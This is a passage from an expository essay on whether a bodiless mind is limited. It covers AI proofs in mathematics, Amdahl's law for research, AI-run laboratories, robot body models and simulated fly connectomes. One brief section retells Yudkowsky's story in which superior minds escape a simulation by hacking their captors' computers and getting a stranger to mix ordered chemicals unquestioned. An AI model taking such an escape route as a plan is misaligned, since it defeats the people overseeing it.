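The second result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and a paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lowers it to at most 9/4, or 2.25. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, n³ is a billion, while n to the power 9/4 is about 5.6 million. The actual number of steps also depends on a constant factor, which can be so large that such a method saves time only on enormous matrices. The exponent can't go below 2 because the answer alone contains n² numbers, and this limit applies to every mind, with or without a body.

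According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof-checking software Lean, this paper was one of 722 in OpenAI's October release, about 45% of which include Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code had a sign error, so the release has three fewer results. The rest cover subjects as different as tilings, scheduling and quantum computing, so it is hard to attribute the results to luck or to a trick that works on one kind of problem.

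The third result concerns a theory that the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954. Theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, explains that physicists use these theories with well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory could be built on sensible axioms. OpenAI's proof did this for the pure theory, without matter. Proving this is the first part of a Millennium Prize problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the whole problem.

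A committee of five experts examined OpenAI's proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is checking whether it proves the announced theorem. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was a bit too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues had said that a large language model produced the proof.

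### Which ceilings are left

These results refute the claim that a mind without a body can't do better than the best humans at anything, and the narrower claim that it can't do so in fields that depend on abstract reasoning. Mathematicians had been working on the unit distance problem for 80 years, and no person has ever produced hundreds of research papers across so many subjects in one go. These facts answer the objection that a machine that solves a few famous problems isn't far better than people, since people solve them too.

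The machines' lead over people is clearest in proving theorems, and less clear in explaining why a proof works. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof about games in which the players share entangled particles. He found the model's account of its reasoning interesting but opaque, with a leap of intuition in the middle. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. Having a body doesn't seem likely to help here, since Yuen wanted to know about the wider theory.

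Success in mathematics also can't tell us how well a machine would do at everything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. The same paper argues that a system's strange errors don't, on their own, show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. So the theorems don't prove that a language model could run a kitchen, and its trouble with a dishwasher doesn't prove that it is unintelligent. Several possible ceilings are unaffected by the mathematics:

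| What a mind without a body might be unable to do | What the results of 2026 tell us | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Surpass people at anything | It can | Nothing needed |
| Surpass people at proving theorems | It can | Nothing needed |
| Judge things by touch, taste or smell as well as people do | Nothing | Sensors, and examples labelled by people |
| Master skills that are hard to put into words, such as throwing a pot | Nothing | A robot to practise with |
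| Discover facts that existing data don't settle | Nothing | Instruments, or people to run experiments |

The Yang–Mills proof is an example of the last row. It shows that the theory makes mathematical sense, but physicists know that theories of this type describe real forces only because they have measured what particles do. Kelly goes too far in saying that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. They might well find things in old data that everyone else had missed. But they would eventually run out of data and need a new machine and the time to use it.

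A human genius locked in a library would have the same problem, so these limits apply to minds without equipment more than to machines as such. A doctor who can't feel a lump through the skin can order a scan. The scan may be better or worse than the hand, depending on the lump and the scanner, and there is no general reason to expect the hand to be better. Skills like pottery are harder to learn without a body, since watching and reading don't seem to be enough for people. But a machine that needs practice could practise using one robot or many.

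### Whether borrowing from people sets a limit

A defender of embodied cognition can reply that OpenAI's models depended on human bodies, because they learned from text by people who had counted on their fingers, drawn triangles and walked from place to place. Pothos and Widdows ask what about human minds made it possible to invent quantum mechanics, and they count embodiment among the essential ingredients of complex scientific theories. People with bodies also invented Yang–Mills theory, and the model only proved something about it.

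There is plenty of evidence for borrowing. Douglas and colleagues complain that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Yuen says that the proof he examined starts where his own paper left off, but that it goes beyond the limits of his strategy, using techniques that specialists in other areas of mathematics probably know between them. No single person knows all of those areas well, but a model can learn from papers in all of them. So even a model that could only combine what people already knew could do things that no individual could.

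Borrowing doesn't limit people to the level of their teachers, either. Students learn calculus from books and sometimes go on to prove theorems that the books' writers could not. Going beyond a teacher depends on having a way to check new ideas that the teacher can't judge. In mathematics, anyone can check each step of a proof, and a program like Lean can do it automatically. In Go, the final score shows whether a new strategy won. The first version of AlphaGo started by learning from a large collection of human games and went on to beat the best players. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger.

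A model trained only to imitate people is less likely to overtake them, because its training treats an answer better than a person's as a mistake. The same may be true where human judgment is the only standard. A model that learns to describe wine from tasting notes has no independent way of finding out that the tasters were wrong. It also has less to learn from, because the notes leave out most of what the tasters experienced. The language models' poor match with human ratings of the senses and movement suggests that this is a disadvantage, and in such fields learning from human accounts might keep a machine below the human level. A chemical sensor would give it something to check the notes against.

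Anyone who makes the reply about borrowed bodies therefore gives up most of what the argument for a ceiling needed. Perhaps no machine could have learned mathematics if nobody with a body had ever done any. But people have already done it and written it down, and a machine that starts from their work doesn't have to stop where they did.

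## What faster thinking cannot speed up

In mathematics, a mind on a server can find an answer and check it using only the computer. Most other subjects require facts about the world, and some of those facts take time to collect. If the claim about reach is right, a mind without a body can know and achieve less than one with a body. How much less depends on how much it could work out from a few observations and how long it would have to wait for more.

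### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a great intelligence could learn an enormous amount from very little. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one each second, and a human race much brighter than ours realises that the flashes encode pictures of another universe. The first picture consists of 4,194,304 flashes, each either bright or dim, and takes seven weeks to arrive. Others follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third, people have largely worked out how objects in that universe move. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a serious hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might prefer Isaac Newton's simpler theory.

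Yudkowsky reasons from how much information a picture can hold. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining theories, weighted by their probability. Ten bits could therefore pick out one theory from 1,024 equally likely ones, and 30 bits could pick out one from about a billion. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, which seems more than enough to identify the laws of physics. However, he acknowledges that a bit carries no information about things it doesn't correlate with, and that repeated information doesn't count twice.

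The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, answered him in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Suppose the frames are a tenth of a second apart and show that the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres. It fell 4.9 centimetres in the first interval and 14.7 in the second, so it is speeding up by 9.8 metres per second every second. That is a real discovery, but many theories explain it equally well:

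| Why the apple speeds up | What could test the explanation |
|---|---|
| The Earth's mass attracts it | Measuring how the pull changes with distance |
| The ground exerts a constant force on it | Dropping things from much higher up |
| An unseen property, like electric charge, draws it to the ground | Comparing many different materials |
| The room is inside an accelerating spaceship | Looking outside |
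| The video is an animation | Nothing in the video itself |

Some of these theories make different predictions about the apple, but a webcam could not detect the difference. If Newton is right, gravity gets stronger by about three parts in ten million as the apple falls one metre. If gravity depended on the cube of the distance instead of the square, the increase would be about five parts in ten million.

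A second apple falling beside the first would make matters worse, because the attraction between them is too weak to see, and its apparent absence would look like evidence that masses don't attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. Without any breeze, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for this distance is ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation leaves out the apple's mass.) When Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in the 1790s, he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

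The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton is just as hard to see. Mercury's orbit drifts about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends passing starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree. titotal opens the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics whose code contains neither theory of gravity.

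Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. Perhaps it would, since mathematicians had worked out the geometry Einstein needed before anyone had a use for it. But a mind that can list every possible theory still has to find out which one is true. A real webcam would show more than an apple, and shadows or coloured fringes might rule out some theories, but each new frame would usually add less than the one before. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the fourth picture adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

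A real superhuman mind wouldn't start with three frames, as titotal admits. It could read Cavendish's results and everything physicists have published since. But it would get stuck on questions that depend on things nobody has measured yet, where more data of the kind it already had wouldn't help. It could probably work out which observation it needed much faster than people could, but somebody or something would still have to make that observation.

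### How much of research is thinking

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If a machine does the thinking a thousand times faster, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the experiments still take 20 days. If p is the share of the time that goes on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

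Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction p = 0.8 of the work can be done s = 1,000 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.0008), or about 5. Making the machine a million times faster than people instead of a thousand would save less than two more hours.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
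|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Mathematics belongs near the bottom of this table, or below it. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that programs can check candidate solutions in mathematics at negligible cost, often as soon as the candidates are generated, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This is one reason AI's 2026 results in mathematics are a poor guide to how fast it will cure diseases.

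The formula assumes that the faster thinker runs the same experiments in the same way, which is unlikely. If the 20 days of waiting were for 20 one-day experiments, and better reasoning made 15 of them unnecessary, the project would take just over five days and the speed-up would be almost 20.

Some evidence suggests that choosing experiments better can reduce how many are needed. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum, measured each result and chose the next mixture without human help. A language model needed fewer attempts than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. Mixing dyes is an easy problem, but better choices can also help with harder ones. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60, after chemists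 corrected the computer's model using what they knew about the reactions. The improvement came from human knowledge and better selection of experiments, and the reactions didn't have to run any faster.

Running experiments at the same time can save even more time. If none of the 20 experiments depended on another's result, a laboratory with enough equipment could do them all in one day, for a speed-up of about 93. But researchers often can't design one experiment until they have seen the result of the last. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed short strands of DNA to stick to particular proteins, testing about a thousand candidates in each of three rounds. For the protein myoglobin, the share of new designs that worked fell from 10.2% to 3.7% and then rose to 33.5%. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the journalist 张 (2026)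 reports a similar setback in Google's automated laboratory. The system seemed to have found better molecules for myoglobin, but a control experiment showed that they didn't really recognise it. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the control, testing more molecules of the same kind at once wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

A simulation can replace an experiment if it is accurate, but checking its accuracy usually requires experiments. Google's researchers gave an AI system pictures of bacterial colonies grown with certain amounts of a chemical and asked it to predict how colonies would look with amounts in between. The predicted colonies were too round, but on three of four measures of shape they did not differ significantly from the real ones. Biologists could use such predictions to skip some experiments with intermediate amounts, but not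 to find out what a completely new genetic circuit would do.

### Limits that a body would not remove

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve. Processes in the outside world take their own time, so cells need days to grow however clever the biologist is. Some questions lack the data needed to answer them, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, customs and the need to avoid harming people rule out some shortcuts, and no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics.

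A body would help mainly with the missing data. A biologist with hands still has to wait for cells to grow and get permission to test a drug on patients. A body would not help much with chaos either. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately gives only about ten more days of useful forecasts. Better sensors are useful, but it makes no difference whether they are on a robot or a weather station.

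Amodei thinks many of these limits will loosen over time. A clever enough biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or build an instrument that speeds up a slow measurement. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His best example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind it, but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it, even though they may already have had most of the necessary facts.

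The formula describes how long one project takes, while Amodei is talking about how many discoveries people make in a year. His claim is therefore compatible with the formula, even though speeding up a single project tenfold would require thinking to take up at least 90% of the time. A hundred projects that each take five years can produce 20 discoveries a year if they start at different times. With enough laboratories, a mind that could run many copies of itself could make discoveries much more often even if no single discovery came much sooner, though a patient waiting for one particular cure would benefit less.

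### Laboratories that take orders from AI

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and mix the contents with DNA and other chemicals, and the mixture produces the protein. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for cheaper mixtures at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks's laboratory in Boston. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure how much of it each mixture produced.

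GPT-5 chose the chemicals and their amounts, interpreted the results and designed the next round. Software rejected any design the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robotic arms moved plastic plates, each with hundreds of tiny wells, between machines that dispensed liquids, kept the mixtures warm and measured the glow. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, wrote the instructions the machines followed, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. When the first measurements varied too much, they also changed some of the solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately.

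After six rounds over six months, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more per litre. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from GPT-5. Results jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, better data and a paper describing the previous record, and switched to the improved DNA and extract. The new mixture may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, only six showed up clearly in a standard test.

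The experiment still helps show where the time went. GPT-5's designs covered 29,527 mixtures, and most needed about 20 hours to react. Run one after another, the reactions would have taken 67 years. If all the mixtures in each round had reacted at the same time, the six rounds would have taken five days. The project took six months, so the reactions probably didn't hold it up. Preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing the procedure must have taken much longer, and better organisation or more robots could speed up all of these.

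Google's system Co-Scientist saved time differently, by reducing the number of experiments needed while each one took as long as usual. Its developers connected it to a furnace in which hot gases react and leave a very thin crystal on a surface. Published recipes for such crystals often fail in a different furnace, and researchers can spend months adjusting them. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026) reports that the system tailored recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and that three semiconductors grew at the first attempt. A growth run took about an hour, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), and the researchers had never grown two of the three materials in that furnace before.

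The researchers had more trouble with a harder task, which was to find a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material usually made with dangerous chemicals. Co-Scientist proposed 272 recipes, people chose the most promising, and after 25 rounds they had a crystal that resembled the material they wanted, though they haven't yet confirmed its atomic structure. When they tried to make it again, they succeeded only 11.5% of the time. Worn seals were letting oxygen into the furnace, a fault that no improvement in the AI's chemistry would have fixed. After the researchers cleaned the tube and replaced the seals, the success rate rose to 68%.

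### Borrowed hands

A mind without a body can also get people to act for it. In Yudkowsky's story, humans live in a simulation run by slow and not very intelligent aliens. They escape by hacking the aliens' computers, ordering chemicals and paying a stranger to mix them when they arrive by post. Amodei expects powerful AI to tell people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students.

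Anthropic has already had Claude design proteins to bind to chosen targets, and hired an outside company to make and test them. Twist Bioscience evaluated 1,260 designs for 15 targets in less than three weeks, according to its *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. Ginkgo offers remote access to more than 70 instruments. Customers can describe an experiment in ordinary language and immediately get a price, according to Talamanou in *Your Weekly TechBio News*. An AI agent with a budget could use such a service much as a scientist does.

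Whether this counts as having a body depends on who or what carries out the AI's requests. If a body is something a mind senses and acts through, the mind doesn't have to own it or be in the same building. The robots in Boston fitted that definition while GPT-5 was choosing mixtures and receiving measurements, although they were a strange body, since people had to keep them supplied and GPT-5 couldn't reprogram their movements. Hired technicians, however, have minds of their own and decide how to carry out a request and what to mention afterwards, so it seems more natural to call them helpers than parts of the AI's body.

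For the claim about reach, how well the arrangement works matters more than what it is called. It is better than having a body in one respect, because a mind with enough money could hire a thousand laboratories at once. But hired laboratories are slow to respond. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some of GPT-5's mixtures sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Stopping a machine can take time too. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) added a monitoring system to a popular low-cost robot that moves liquids between containers. The robot could stop only between steps of its program, so it took about 13 seconds to halt. That delay may be harmless when the robot is filling test tubes, but a machine about to fall over would need to react much sooner.

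Precision can suffer as well. Setty and colleagues explain that these cheap robots lack the pressure sensors that more expensive ones use to check whether they have drawn up any liquid. The robot can carry on with an empty pipette, and the mind directing it may then blame its theory for the failed experiment. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists similar problems in biology, including contamination and mixed-up samples. People in the room can notice a strange smell or a cracked tube without being asked to look, but a remote mind learns about such things only if a sensor detects them or somebody reports them.

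A mind that uses other people's hands also depends on what those people can and will do. GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have made its mixtures cheaper, but the team couldn't buy most of them, so most went untested. Suppliers can refuse an order, and a technician who wonders what is in the vials can stop mixing them. Yudkowsky's plan works because the stranger doesn't ask what is in them. A mind with its own robots would face fewer refusals and delays, but it, rather than human helpers, would have to notice when a seal leaks or a joint has worn loose.

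## How a mind gets to know the body it controls

A mind can notice that a joint has worn loose only if it knows how the joint moved before. That knowledge is part of its body model, an internal estimate of the body's shape, position and response to commands. Intelligence alone doesn't supply this model, because much of it is specific to one machine. Two robots from the same factory can have different amounts of friction in their gears, and reasoning about robots in general won't reveal which has more. McGeer understood the mechanics of his walker very well but still had to measure its legs.

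Part of a body model is about the present. Proprioception is the sense of where one's own limbs are and how they are moving. People have nerve endings in their muscles and joints for this, and most robots have a sensor at each joint that measures its angle. Another part is about what will happen next. A forward model predicts the body's next state from its present state and a command. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, write this as:

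q⁺ = f(q, u)

Here q is the current state (such as the joint angles), u is the command to the motors, and q⁺ is the state a moment later.

### A sensor that is wrong by two degrees

Imagine a robot arm that moves in a flat plane and has two rigid links, each 30 centimetres long. If a is the angle of the shoulder and b the angle of the elbow, the hand is at:

x = 30 cos a + 30 cos(a + b)

y = 30 sin a + 30 sin(a + b)

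Suppose the shoulder sensor reads 0 degrees when the true angle is 2 degrees. With the arm straight, the robot calculates that its hand is 60 centimetres directly ahead, but the hand is 2.1 centimetres to one side of that point. That could be enough to knock over a glass instead of grasping it. With the elbow bent at a right angle, the hand is closer to the shoulder, and the same error puts the estimate off by only 1.5 centimetres.

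Thinking harder won't help, because the calculation is correct but its input is wrong. A camera would show that the hand had missed, but not why. With the arm straight, an elbow sensor that was wrong by four degrees would put the hand within half a millimetre of where the other error would put it. Bending the elbow would show which error was responsible, because the elbow error would still move the hand 2.1 centimetres, while the other would move it by a different amount. A clever mind could find the fault with very few movements, but it would still need to move the arm and see the results.

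General-purpose AI models have had trouble with an even more basic task, telling which body is theirs. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave several models pictures of two identical simulated humanoids, along with the joint angles of one of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the right body 62% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%, when guessing would be right half the time. A network that the researchers trained for the task was right 99.5% of the time, without being told which body was which. It learned from the fact that a robot's joint angles match one of the bodies in a picture taken at the same moment, but probably none in a picture taken at another time.

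The network's choices then served as training data for a three-dimensional body model. A real humanoid used a model of this kind to reach for a small lamp and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. Mistakes about which body was the robot's own would have made the model less accurate. When the researchers deliberately swapped the two bodies in a fifth of the training data, the overlap between the predicted and true body fell from 90% to 77%.

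A simple body is much easier to understand. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, let an OpenAI model drive a small wheeled robot with a camera, using commands to go forward, reverse or turn. On one run the model drove so far that a toy penguin left the camera's view, and it correctly worked out that the penguin must now be to its left. So it had at least a rough forward model, which it must have got from text and images. It reached the penguin in four of five trials, and in the other the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensors to feel. Spinelli and Martins think their results challenge the view that a mind needs a body to develop physical understanding. Their study was very small, though, and a robot that can only drive and turn gives a mind far less to learn than a humanoid with 29 joints.

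### A man who has to watch his limbs

When Ian Waterman was 19, a viral infection led to the loss of touch and proprioception everywhere below his neck. The nerves that carried commands to his muscles still worked, his intelligence was unaffected, and he had 19 years of experience with his body. But at first he couldn't make any controlled movement, according to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*.

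Over several years, he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about what they should do. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* reports that he has no stretch reflexes, which normally tighten a muscle when something pulls on it. If he can't see his hand and it isn't touching anything, he seems to have no idea where it is.

Moving this way takes a lot of Waterman's attention. He has to plan every action in advance, and even sitting requires thought. A head cold is enough to send him to bed, because he can't move unless he can think clearly. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* describes a woman, GL, whose loss begins higher up, at the mouth. She never walked unaided again, and gave up trying because it demanded too much of her.

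Waterman's recovery shows that a mind can replace proprioception with sight and reasoning, at least for everyday movements. This might be easier for a machine, which could assign a separate program to watch each limb. But it would need a clear view of every limb, and a machine with a new body would have no earlier experience of controlling it.

### How robots learn about their own bodies

The traditional method is calibration. Engineers move a robot into several positions, measure where its hand is, and adjust the numbers in its body model until the model's predictions match the measurements. In Chen and Tan's *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), an arm moves one joint at a time while an outside camera tracks a marker on its hand. Because only that joint is moving, the marker's path shows the joint's axis of rotation.

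Another method is to work out all the joints together. For a simulated arm with seven joints, this meant finding 34 unknown numbers. Each measurement of the hand supplies six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, so at least six measurements are needed. Four measurements gave unstable answers, and eight were enough to bring the error below a millimetre.

A robot can also choose its own test movements. Roboticists at Cornell University showed this in 2006 with a four-legged robot that started without a description of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement and measured how its body tilted. Its software generated 15 possible body models that could explain the measurements, looked for a movement for which their predictions differed as much as possible, and had the robot make that movement next. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out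 a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, corrected its model and found a new way to walk. Choosing movements this way produced more accurate models than moving at random, for the same reason that bending the elbow helps to find the faulty sensor.

Later robots learned from video of themselves. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) filmed an arm with four joints as it moved through thousands of positions. They used about 10,000 images and the matching joint angles to train a neural network to predict which points in space the arm would occupy. The robot could then plan a path around obstacles. When they fitted a bent part to imitate damage, the camera images no longer matched the predictions, and further training on new images corrected the model. However, *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) points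 out that the method relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background.

Li and colleagues controlled robots without using joint sensors. Twelve cameras filmed each robot for two to three hours while it carried out random commands, and a network learned how every visible point on the robot moves when a command changes slightly. After that, the system needed only one camera to control the robot. One of the robots was a soft, air-powered hand that cost $300. Such hands are hard to describe with equations because soft materials bend in complicated ways and weaken with use. With a conventional robot hand, the errors were less than 3 degrees at each joint and less than 4 millimetres at each fingertip.

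A body model can look right and still be wrong about where the body is. Chen and Tan compared two models of the same simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. Their pictures were almost equal in quality, and changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored better. But one model misplaced the hand by an average of 2.5 millimetres and the other by 34. The models' internal calculations did not reveal the problem either. Both predicted that the hand would end up within about 0.03 millimetres of its targets, but when the simulated arm carried out the movements, it missed by an average of 2.3 millimetres with one model and 7.6 with the other.

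Their method also worked on a real arm with six joints. The learned model typically predicted the hand's position to within 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model. Finding out how well each model guided reaching required moving the arm and measuring where it went. When the arm reached for targets without correcting itself along the way, the standard model did slightly better, with a typical miss of 4.8 millimetres instead of 6.0.

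### Why skills learned in simulation can fail

A policy that learns in simulation learns to control the simulated body, which is never identical to the real one. *Physical AI* (2026) lists many possible differences for humanoids, including mass distribution, joint friction and motor strength. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a mismatch in the motors and the software that drives them can spoil a robot's performance even if the rest of the simulation is perfect.

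Gears cause some of the trouble because they usually have slack, called backlash. When a motor reverses, it turns a little before the joint follows. In the 60-centimetre arm, one degree of slack at the shoulder would let the outstretched hand drift by about a centimetre. Real motors also need time to build up force. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that this delay changes when and how hard a robot's feet push on the ground, so robots that were stable in simulation often fall. Soft ground takes a lot of computing power to simulate, so many policies are trained only on hard, flat floors and then fail on carpet or grass.

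Engineers can measure the real robot and correct the simulation, or they can train the policy on many simulated bodies with different masses and friction. The second method doesn't require precise measurements, but the real body has to fall within the range the policy was trained on. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead changes the robot to suit the policy. A small controller at each joint makes the real motor respond like the idealised one in the simulation, which works as long as the motor is fast and strong enough.

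### Touch and force

Text and video contain little of what a hand feels. A video of someone picking up a glass shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they squeeze. Simulations don't supply this information well either. As *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains, most of them treat objects as rigid and simplify their surfaces, because calculating how soft materials deform and how friction varies would take too much computing power. Policies trained in these simulations don't learn to make full use of touch.

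Tactile sensors can supply some of what is missing. A typical sensor is a pad on a robot's finger with many small elements that respond to contact. Their readings can form an image of the contact, or a program can convert them into forces in three directions. The force pressing straight into the pad indicates how firmly the robot is gripping, and sideways forces can be a sign that an object is about to slip.

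Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could use such readings. The model controlled a simulated robot in five tasks, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, with 20 attempts at each:

| What the model received | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Camera images only | 14% |
| Touch only | 16% |
| Camera images and tactile images | 30% |
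| Camera images and forces written as text | 50% |
| Camera images, tactile images and forces as text | 48% |

The model did much better with forces written as text than with tactile images, probably because it was already familiar with numbers but had learned from very few tactile images, despite training on a vast number of ordinary photographs. It also seemed to interpret the numbers correctly. When the force on the bottle rose sharply, it moved back, corrected the position and tried again.

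So a language model can reason about touch without having felt anything, if someone supplies a sensor and translates the readings. But even with the most useful information, half the attempts failed. All the forces also came from a simulator, and real contact would probably be harder. Three numbers for force leave out much of what a fingertip detects, such as whether a surface is rough or sticky.

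### Controlling an extra thumb

People can learn to use body parts they weren't born with. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* describes the Third Thumb, a robotic finger that attaches to the little-finger side of the right hand. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes, pressing with the left toe to move it sideways and with the right toe to bend it. Pressing harder moves it further. To use it, the wearer has to learn a forward model that connects the toes to a finger on the hand.

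The brain may begin to adapt quickly. In *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb*, people practised with a different robotic finger for a few minutes and then imagined grasping objects with it. The researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement, and found that the pattern of signals to the forearm and hand muscles had changed. They suggest that the brain may rapidly add the extra finger to its body model, but people may also have simply been planning a different grip with the muscles they already had.

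In most studies of extra limbs, as *Bodily ownership of an independent supernumerary limb* points out, people control the new limb with an existing one, so these experiments don't show that a brain can control a completely new limb directly. People who wear the Third Thumb control it with their toes, which they have moved all their lives, and only have to learn what those movements now do. This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of steering an octopus-like robot from a console than to Chollet's human brain inside an octopus. But an artificial mind could do the same, by sending familiar commands to software that translates them for a new body.

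### Fly brains in simulated bodies

Researchers have also tried connecting a copy of an animal's nervous system to a new body. They start from a connectome, a map of the animal's neurons and their connections. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Its brain was a simplified simulation of about 140,000 neurons, based on the connectome of a real fly's brain, and its body had 87 joints.

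Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few neurons in the virtual fly's brain set its speed and direction, while ready-made controllers, trained to imitate a real fly's walk, moved its legs. The company compares those neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron would affect the body. The fly also had simulated eyes, but their input had little effect on its behaviour.

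Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and other scientists objected. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected the nervous system of a worm to a simulated fly body. They trained a separate network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A realistic walk is therefore weak evidence that a fly's brain is controlling the body. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

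Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues made a more careful attempt in October (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). They included the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that control the legs, and didn't train any part of the network. Two fixed rules connected the network to the body. One turned smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and the other turned the network's output into steps. The fly reached 95% of the sources of a smell. With its connections shuffled, it reached only 18%, which seemed to show that a real fly's wiring makes navigation possible.

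Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt this experiment from the published description and came to a different conclusion. Part of the second rule slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, which turned the fly towards it. The brain contributed a single number for how attractive the smell was. Without that part of the rule, the fly found about two of the 32 sources, no more than it would have found by wandering at random. Muñoz Arias then kept the rule but replaced the brain's number with a fixed one:

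| Nervous system | Sources reached using its own number | Sources reached using the fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Without the neurons that evaluate smells | 2.7 | 24.8 |

The rebuilt fly did worse than the original, which reached about 30 sources, so the two versions must differ in some way. But the fixed number made the shuffled fly navigate as well as the intact one, so the rule controlled the steering, at least in the rebuilt version.

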